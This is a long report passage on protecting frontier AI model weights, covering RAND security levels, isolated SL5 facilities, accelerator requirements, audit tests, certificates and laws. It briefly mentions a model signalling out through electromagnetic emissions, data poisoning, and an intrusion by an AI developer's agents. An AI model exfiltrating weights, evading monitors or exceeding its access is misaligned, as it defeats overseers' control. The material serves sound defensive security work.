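| Monitoring | Automatic anomaly detection, sampled human review, decoys | Hardware protection for logs; a delay for review | Rigorous device inspections |
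| Zero trust, on CISA's maturity scale | "Advanced" | "Optimal" | No higher stage exists |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3, even authorised employees can't read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

- They use a narrow interface that the security team has certified, such as one that accepts text and returns tokens.
- They run any code they like on a server whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year.
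- They work without output limits on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

RAND first includes isolation at SL3, as an option for researchers who need the most freedom. RAND would allow 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights.

The operator needs to limit the cluster's total output as well as each researcher's. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with about 50 accounts. Together these accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, four times the size of the compressed example model, so an attacker who took over all of them could send out the whole model in three months. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful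 to legitimate work.

RAND judged in mid-2024 that confidential computing was not ready for production, so a central part of SL4 was not yet achievable. It considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security community to achieve it. It also recommended developing an HSM-like device for machine learning that would hold the weights and answer requests without releasing the weights.

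### What has changed since 2024

Confidential computing on GPUs is now practical, which brings SL4 closer for developers that can also guard their servers against physical attacks.

There are now detailed proposals for SL5 facilities, but apparently no working example. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo recommended starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. RAND published a design for such a site a year later.

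### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for trained models. The design relies on strict partitioning, one-way data diodes, and formally verified protocols for communication between partitions.

A data diode usually consists of an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. No software flaw can reverse the flow of data, because the receiving end has no light source. Ordinary internet protocols don't work over a diode, since the receiver can't confirm what has arrived. A computer on the sending side therefore adds error-correcting data or sends everything more than once, and a computer on the receiving side reassembles the data.

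An inference site needs to receive prompts and send answers. It could use one diode for each direction:

1. A gateway outside the site puts the prompt into a fixed format with a maximum length.
2. The inbound diode carries it to a checking device, which discards anything in the wrong format.
3. The model produces an answer in a partition with no other outside connection.
4. Another device checks the answer's format and length, and counts it against an output limit.
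5. The outbound diode carries the answer to the gateway.

Two diodes in opposite directions allow two-way communication, so they don't by themselves stop a thief who controls the model servers from hiding weights in the answers. The diodes force all traffic through the checking devices, and nobody can send commands to the outgoing checker through its own diode. The output limit restricts how much a thief can hide.

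Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. Engineers can verify a small message checker this way, but not realistically all the software on a model server. The proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. RAND therefore includes only the features the facility needs and uses formal methods for the components that matter most.

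In their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe a way to reach such a design. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, described the data centre as a kind of factory, and removed every unnecessary step and feature. Their facility tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software on custom equipment, restricts what people can bring in, and has very few staff on site. Comer works at RAND, and these choices closely match RAND's published proposal, although the slides call for no networking at all and RAND's report allows limited connectivity.

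RAND says developers can build these facilities today with proven technologies. This conflicts with its 2024 judgement less than it seems to, because the new design excludes training and most ordinary customers. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so its claim is about the available components, not a complete, tested facility.

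### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Training and research are harder to isolate than inference. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) address both in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 with participants from AI developers, government and data centre companies. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

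Version 0.1 adds requirements to NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. It focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. It aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. It also warns that, without a change of course, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

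The main intended user is a developer close to that point. Thiergart and colleagues expect that developer's best models to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, which makes it easier to justify cutting those models off from the internet.

The draft puts one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks but can link several secure buildings. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which contain the protected models and every system that reads their weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and enclaves can't connect directly to each other. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media such as disks.

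Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers have more freedom in the outer network. For example, an AI model in the enclave can design an experiment for a confined machine outside it to run.

### What the draft requires of accelerators

Accelerators in an enclave have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation:

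| Requirement | What it protects against | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator itself blocks the server from its memory | Compromised server software | Depends on a TEE in the server's processor |
| The accelerator verifies all code before running it | Malicious calculations | Depends on the same TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone tapping the links | Available, with some loss of bandwidth |
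| A permanent hardware identity and attestation | Fake or altered accelerators | Available |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Someone opening the hardware | NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks |

Current accelerators also have no defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker who controls the server runs individually authorised operations in an order that copies the weights out. One solution is for the accelerator's firmware to check the order, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does. Another is to combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these can't leak data. The second approach takes more engineering but doesn't require the chip maker's help.

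Developers need to negotiate these features while a chip is still being designed, because they can't add them afterwards. When the chips arrive, developers should test a sample to confirm, for instance, that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

### What the draft requires of encryption and buildings

Each connection between facilities needs at least two network encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. Both must have FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation or better. If a state has a 5% chance of knowing a way through each one, its chance of getting through both is 0.25%, assuming the flaws are independent. Two products that use the same encryption library may share a flaw, so the developer should check which components they have in common.

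The second encryptor makes the connection less reliable. If each encryptor works 99.9% of the time and the link shuts down whenever either fails, expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. The draft's open questions include how to add spare encryptors without creating an unprotected route.

Traffic leaving an enclave's secure area needs hardened or alarmed conduit, even though it is already encrypted. Racks in an enclave must reduce electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This guards against outside eavesdroppers and against a model that might vary the emissions to send a message. The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, with no wireless devices and at least two cleared people present.

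### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against the most capable states. The alternative is Type 1 equipment, which the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies to what the draft describes as a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get it. A private developer could start with two Level 3 devices and design its links so that it can swap in Type 1 devices if the government cooperates. The choice matters less for a developer with a single enclave, because its weights don't have to cross a long-distance link.

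It is also uncertain whether any number of encryptors can secure such links against these attackers. If not, training one model at several sites may be impractical. The draft mentions a speculative method in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. For the example model, one set of updates at two bytes per weight is 2 terabytes, which fits on a disk. But ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, which is 8,640 times a day if a step takes ten seconds.

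A private company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors them. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief or site security manager certifies that the building meets the rules, which may provide much less assurance than government accreditation.

Training data still has to enter the isolated network. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. A 10-gigabit data diode could carry 10 terabytes in 2.2 hours, but no known method can reliably find poisoned examples that a capable attacker has hidden in the data. The draft therefore requires a separate staging area, automatic screening and human review of suspicious data, along with more research on detection. It doesn't set a bandwidth limit for enclaves.

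### The case for connected infrastructure

The confidential inference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is meant to protect a model on a provider's connected servers, so the developer doesn't have to own the building or isolate it. RAND's experts supported this approach in 2024, agreeing overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step and would be a major improvement.

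Securing a connected cluster also protects more copies of a model, because a developer can use confidential computing across a large fleet without customers noticing much, while an isolated facility protects only the copies inside it. Isolation has also failed before. RAND lists digital access to isolated networks as an attack vector, and one of its sources reports that Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in through hacked suppliers.

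Equipment can also arrive with a back door installed, and isolation doesn't remove that risk. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of components from China.

### The case for isolation

Advocates of isolation argue that commercial confidential computing was not designed to stop a state attacker. Its makers exclude physical attacks from its threat model, but a state can place an employee in a data centre or intercept a server on its way there. The protected software is also too large to verify completely, and a state may already know of a flaw in it. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from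 a determined and capable state.

Stuxnet is also weaker evidence against isolation than it appears. Its attackers had to get a small program into a facility, whereas a model thief has to get a large file out. Strict searches and the lack of a network connection make that much harder. Isolation is therefore a stronger defence against theft of weights than against sabotage. It protects the techniques behind a model least, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

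The two approaches can work together. Thiergart and colleagues require attestation and encrypted accelerator links inside their isolated enclaves, so they dispute only whether these features are enough on a connected system. The programme for a July workshop included talks on both approaches (NIST, 2026). The evidence favours isolation for defending against a state's top-priority operations, and confidential computing for models that must serve the public. But there is no public record of either design being tested against a top-priority state operation.

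### What isolation costs

Research slows down because every new program for the enclave needs testing and a signature. Suppose a researcher needs twenty attempts to debug a tool for studying the model's internal workings. This might take two days with interactive access, but it takes four weeks if each version waits one working day for approval. She can save time by first testing the tool on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, but some faults will appear only with the real one.

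An isolated facility is also slower to update. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires production systems to install critical security updates within seven days, whereas the inference data centre RAND describes runs fixed software. An old flaw is less dangerous when nobody can reach it from the internet, but a dishonest employee or a malicious prompt could still exploit it. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network to repair an urgent fault, so some outages will last longer.

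Customers lose the most from isolation, because an isolated model can't search the web or call outside tools while it answers, and service may be slow or intermittent. The output limit also makes a large public service impossible. If a 1-terabyte model can send out only 1% of its size each year, its limit is 10 gigabytes, or about 2,500 bits per second, roughly the speed of a 1980s telephone modem. The example fleet sends out 126 terabytes of text a year, 12,600 times that limit.

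The same limit could be enough for internal use. Shared among 500 employees, it gives each about 13,700 tokens a day, or roughly 10,000 words. That is plenty for reading results but too little for AI agents that write code all day. To use fewer tokens, the draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results, or sending out only an experiment's plan for a less capable model to carry out. RAND advises calculating limits from a tenth of the model's size or less, to allow for compression, which would leave each employee about 1,000 words a day. Even compressed, the example model would take more than 14 years to copy out at the higher limit, so the stricter limit is probably unnecessary for it.

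Keeping two people at a site around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, which requires at least eight or nine full-time employees, and probably ten to cover holidays. At the $500,000 per employee assumed earlier, ten employees cost $5 million a year. Construction costs far more. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars in funding, and proposes that the government own them and run them through partnerships with companies.

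### One training site and ten serving sites

Suppose a developer owns its training site and three of its ten serving sites, and rents the other seven. It sells access to a general-purpose model from all ten serving sites. It is also training a much stronger model that could automate AI research or carry out serious cyber attacks, and it plans to limit access to that model to 500 employees and a few government customers.

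To compare the options, we assume that a leading state has a 2% chance per year of stealing a model from any one connected site and a 0.5% chance at an isolated site, and that the risks at each site are independent. These percentages are invented, and in practice one software flaw could expose all the connected sites at once.

| Where the model is | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Training site and ten serving sites, all connected | 19.9% |
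| The same sites, with only the training site isolated | 18.7% |
| Connected training site only | 2.0% |
| Isolated training site only | 0.5% |
| Isolated training site and one isolated serving site | 1.0% |

Isolating the training site does little to protect the general-purpose model once ten connected sites have copies. For that model, the developer should spend its money on confidential inference, limits on outbound traffic for each machine and account, and fast detection. The seven rented sites need confidential inference first because the provider's staff have physical access to them.

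The developer should isolate the stronger model from the start of its training. It should put the servers that employees use to run the model in the same facility, so that it doesn't have to transport the weights or build a second isolated site. None of the ten existing serving sites should receive a copy. If the government customers need their own service, a small inference site like RAND's would suit them better than a connection to the training site. Adding this site would double the estimated risk to 1%, which is still far lower than the risk with ten connected copies.

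The developer will probably want to sell some of the models it trains in isolation. It can carry a finished model to the ten sites on encrypted disks, requiring several approvals for the copy and sending the keys separately. Isolation protects the model during training and testing, but afterwards it has only the connected sites' protection. Any other work at the training site that needs internet access or frequent changes should move to a separate cluster.

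The commercial benefit alone may not pay for isolation. If theft of the stronger model would cost the developer $2 billion, cutting the annual risk from 2% to 0.5% would save an expected $30 million a year. That would cover the guards and escorts but not a facility costing tens of billions. Most of the benefit goes to people a thief could harm with the model, which is one reason Nevo thinks such a facility is unlikely without government support.

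The developer can start with the cheaper steps of disconnecting the training cluster from the internet, installing a hardware limit on outbound traffic, and including the draft's security features in its next accelerator contract. It should also arrange access to a small isolated inference site before it finishes training. Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance becomes clear only after training, when it is too late to start building one.

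## Judging whether a developer's controls are in place

A developer can describe any of the controls covered so far without having enabled it, and outsiders usually see only the description. Brundage and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations (2026) concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' security claims are accurate.

An auditor, customer or official must first establish what a developer's security claim covers. Anthropic originally wrote its ASL-3 standard to cover criminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists, among others. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A successful theft by a foreign intelligence service therefore wouldn't show that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard. The auditor also needs a list of every place that holds a copy of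 the weights, because testing the production fleet won't find a forgotten checkpoint on a research server.

### Evidence for each control

| Control | Evidence that the control works | Evidence that leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A list of every identity that can read them now, exported while the auditor watches; a read that fails after its grant expires | A written policy of least privilege |
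| Workload identity | A test job that tries to read another job's checkpoint and gets a logged refusal | A diagram of the identity system |
| Network divisions | Failed connections from one job's servers to another's, and from one baseboard management controller (BMC) to another | A network map |
| Outbound limits | A transfer of random data, timed at the receiving end | A screenshot of the firewall's settings |
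| Keys in a hardware security module (HSM) | A key-use log that matches events the auditor triggered | The HSM's FIPS 140-3 certificate |
| Confidential computing | A live attestation report, and a refused key request from an altered machine | A policy document, or an invoice for suitable GPUs |
| Resets between tenants | Harmless test data that the auditor left on the machine and can't find afterwards | A reset checklist |
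| Signed releases | An altered test model that a production server refuses to load | A signature file stored beside the model |
| Monitoring | A test theft that staff stopped without knowing about it beforehand | A penetration-test summary, or a list of monitoring products |

The auditor can use the documents in the right-hand column to identify what to test, but each document would look the same if the control were switched off.

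To test confidential computing, the auditor picks serving machines at random and sends each one a fresh random number, which must appear in the machine's signed attestation report. She checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and the software fingerprints against the developer's policy. Then she starts one machine in debug mode and another with a retired loading program, and has each request the key to a dummy model. Both requests should be refused. If she samples 60 machines and all pass, she can be 95% confident only that no more than about 5% of the fleet is faulty, which would be 500 machines out of 10,000. Attestation is automatic, so she has little reason to stop at 60.

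Even if every machine passes, the developer may have another route that releases keys without attestation. In the example fleet, a thousand accelerator groups each restart once in 90 days, so the key service should have released the model's key about 1,000 times in that period, each time after a successful attestation. If the log contains 1,040 releases, the developer needs to explain the extra 40.

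A FIPS certificate shows that a laboratory tested a type of HSM. It doesn't show that the developer's root key is in one. Many HSMs can sign a statement that a particular key originated inside the device and can't leave it, and the auditor should ask for that. She can then test whether the stored weights really depend on the key:

1. She has the operator encrypt a dummy checkpoint in the usual way and load it on a test server.
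2. She looks for the resulting requests in the logs of the key management service and the HSM, with the right identity and time.
3. The operator disables the dummy's key and waits until any cached copies should have expired.
4. The server tries to load the checkpoint again. If it succeeds, a readable copy or a spare key exists somewhere.

The operator controls the logs and could edit them before an audit. If the auditor triggers some events without warning and reads the logs directly from storage that nobody can alter, falsifying them becomes much harder.

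### A test theft

A penetration-test summary typically gives the number and severity of the flaws that hired testers found. The testers may have spent two weeks on the company's website and never tried to reach the model weights. Having testers try to steal the weights is a more direct measure of whether the controls work together.

The auditor creates a 144-gigabyte file of random numbers, the same size as the compressed example model, and the operator stores it with the labels, keys and permissions of a real checkpoint. Only a few executives know about the test. The testers start with something a real attacker might have, such as an ordinary researcher's account, a hijacked training job or one server's BMC, and try to send the file to a machine the auditor owns. Random numbers don't compress, so the number of bytes that arrive is a fair measure of how much a thief would have stolen.

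How much of the file is lost depends on both the response time and the outbound rate. If staff cut the connection after an hour, they lose about 3% of the file at 10 megabits per second, but all of it at 10 gigabits per second. Customers therefore need a report to give the outbound rate as well as the time to detection.

One successful test is also weak evidence that staff detect thefts reliably. Even if they catch five test thefts out of five, their true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence, they would have to catch 29 in a row. Few operators will agree to 29 full exercises, but they can automate the later stages and repeat those every week from different machines.

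AI agents need separate tests. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls and monitors before relying on them. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term.) The agencies also recommend outside auditors, and decoys that reveal when an agent exceeds its limits. After an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, outbound restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. An auditor can ask for the dated results of this check, which should exist for every restart.

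### What existing certificates cover

Most developers and data centres can produce some kind of security certificate. The common ones are worth having, but an outsider has to check what a certificate covers before looking at its result.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls in up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. According to the audit firm Plante Moran (2025), most data centres choose security and availability because clients want to see those. A data centre can therefore have a clean report even if the auditor never tested its controls against the confidentiality criteria. The company also chooses which systems to include and pays the auditor.

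Controls on rented clusters are harder to judge because a developer's SOC 2 report may exclude its cloud provider, and the provider's report may list controls that customers have to operate themselves. If each company assigns a control to the other, it is possible that nobody has tested it. The reader has to compare the two reports to find who is responsible for each control. NIST's draft SP 800-239 divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, although the law firm Wiley Rein notes that the draft puts more emphasis on operators.

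An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an organisation has a working system for managing security risks. The organisation also writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has selected and explains why it left others out. An auditor of an AI cluster should read that list before the certificate, since the certificate might cover only the head office and not the cluster.

FedRAMP goes into more technical detail. An independent assessor tests a cloud service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53, and the provider has to keep reporting afterwards. But the authorisation applies to the service that government customers use, and the developer may train its models on a cluster outside that service.

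None of these schemes is designed specifically to counter attacks by states. One American scheme is, but it protects sensitive government information held by contractors, not model weights. According to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, defence contractors that want the top level of certification must implement 24 controls from NIST's SP 800-172 and then pass an assessment by a government centre. NIST revised that publication in May 2026, adding 80 controls and updating the separate guide to testing them. AI developers have no equivalent government assessment for their weights.

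### Where a cluster can pass and still be exposed

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation compared the main standards with the architecture of an AI training cluster. Its finding about the networks between accelerators means an audit can miss by far the largest flow of traffic in the building. If a standard requires the operator to inspect traffic at internal boundaries, an auditor may find well-configured firewalls and record a pass, even though the traffic between accelerators never reaches those firewalls.

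The Foundation points out that an attacker who compromises the management systems can spread across the whole cluster. An auditor should therefore test the management network first and in full, including the software that schedules jobs and controls the accelerator network. An auditor who samples 25 servers out of 2,500 may treat the baseboard management controller (BMC) as just another component of each server, and so test too little of the management network.

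Checkpoints also fit badly into the usual categories, because they are both backups and portable copies of the model. Most standards reward an operator for having several tested backups, so an operator with copies at five sites can score well on recovery while giving a thief five places to steal the model from. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, as summarised by Inside Privacy, recommends "protected" and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. Auditors should check the protection as carefully as the tests.

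The Foundation found other gaps in incident records, supply chains and physical security. Companies have no shared vocabulary for events such as checkpoint manipulation, so someone searching an incident log may miss one that occurred. Only a few suppliers make accelerators and their network cards, so buyers have little power to demand evidence about firmware. Few standards outside classified settings adequately address the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off.

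This comparison of documents covered only training sites with a single owner and tenant, and it doesn't show how often certified clusters fail in practice. The Foundation considers the existing standards sound for the systems they were written for. It recommends starting from SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where an AI cluster needs something different.

### Standards written for AI

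RAND has since done much of that work for one security level. RAND (2024) described its security levels as guidelines and said that nobody should treat them as part of a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a developer can implement the controls in stages within six to twelve months.

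A developer that claimed SL3 before August 2026 can only have meant the looser benchmarks, so an auditor should ask which version it used. A percentage score also leaves out too much, because a developer that meets 95% of the controls still lacks 13 of them, and one of those could be the control on outbound traffic. The standard is too new for anyone to know whether developers that meet it suffer fewer thefts.

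NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes a July workshop that was part of the agency's effort to develop standards. Its programme listed RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 Task Force's overlay and a proposed framework from NIST's AI centre in one session. A speaker from the University of Bristol described applying a British government assessment framework to an AI supercomputer, which suggests that some operators prefer to adapt a scheme that assessors already know. NIST had not announced a finished standard for AI data centres by early October.

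Several other bodies are working on parts of the problem. Slides from NIST (2026) list planned sets of controls for predictive, generative and agentic AI and for AI development. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers 18 control areas, from auditing to the security of employees' devices.

The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for the computing platform. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that they prohibit remote root access, and that the platform's services include separate keys for each tenant, decryption tied to particular hardware, and a "model bill of materials" that records how a model was trained. An auditor can quickly check the rule on root access by trying to log in remotely.

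Other requirements are harder to test as written. A RAND checklist, separate from the SL3 standard, includes the entry "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only". A developer could truthfully check off this entry because its stored files are encrypted, even if its inference servers held a thousand unencrypted copies in memory.

### What developers publish

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Security for model weights is one of the elements it compares. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR used. The policies are mostly promises. The system cards that developers release with new models focus on how the model behaves and contain much less about the data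 centre.

| Developer | Commitments | Self-reports | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and to build central records of critical development work | The 2025 ASL-3 report; the 2026 risk reports, partly redacted | A contractor's leaked key gave outsiders access to models, but only Anthropic has described the case in detail |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that grow with its models' abilities; its own approval for everyone with access | The 2024 description of its clusters; the 2026 incident report | Hugging Face detected the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents |
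| Google | Recommended security levels, from about SL2 to SL4 | A description of its private inference service | NCC Group's audit of that service |
| Meta | A framework for frontier models | A description of WhatsApp's private AI service | Trail of Bits' detailed list of flaws in that service |
| Microsoft | A governance framework for frontier models | Its account of moving signing keys into HSMs | The US government review of the stolen signing key |

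The column of outside findings has nothing on how well any of the five companies protects its model weights. The audits at Google and Meta concern users' data, and the government review concerned email. Trail of Bits' work for Meta shows that a company can fix serious flaws and then publish them without obvious harm.

Anthropic gives the most detail about weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic introduced the protections before it was certain a model required them. But outsiders can't read the caveats Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 report. Hiding details from attackers is reasonable, but an independent auditor could read the caveats in confidence and state publicly whether they change the report's conclusion.

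OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its models or systems "without our direct approval". An outsider could test that by comparing the list of approvals with the list of active accounts, but OpenAI offers neither. AI Lab Watch, a critical blog, complains that Google's security levels are only recommendations, with no way to hold the company to them. The criticism of the framework is fair, but it doesn't show that Google's actual security is weak, and Google has defended large networks against state hackers since Operation Aurora.

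A lack of reported breaches is also poor evidence that controls are in place. IAPS reports that OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. At the time, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents.

### What laws and agreements require

| Instrument | Reaches infrastructure security? | Requires an independent check? |
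|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | Partly: developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partly, along similar lines | No |
| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Yes |
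| White House accord of September 2026 | Only through each company's internal controls | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty, requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show how they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, under which they name the attackers they intend to stop and choose measures to match. METR has written an example framework for developers that follow the code, with RAND's SL3 as the minimum and encryption for unreleased weights. An auditor shouldn't treat this example as law. METR's later version (2025) marks which passages derive from the code or from California's law, and which are METR's own suggestions or general best practice.

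California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration. False statements about compliance can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The state can therefore enforce precise promises, but developers also have a reason to promise little. They must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so they wouldn't have to report a copied model that hasn't yet been used to hurt anyone.

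New York's law follows California's approach. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028, and their value for infrastructure will depend on what auditors have to examine. If auditors only have to check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor under the accord could run every test described above or only read policy documents.

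The White House has also discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic for assessing the most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the details. The assessments concern the cyber risks that models pose, and outsiders can't tell whether they also cover the security of the developer's own clusters.

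Large customers and governments can write these tests into contracts without waiting for better laws. SP 800-53 became binding on many American suppliers in much the same way. A contract could give the customer's auditor the right to two unannounced test thefts a year, live attestation reports on demand and notice within 24 hours if a control fails. A developer might reasonably refuse to let every customer attack its systems, but it could let one independent auditor do so and share the results with all its customers.
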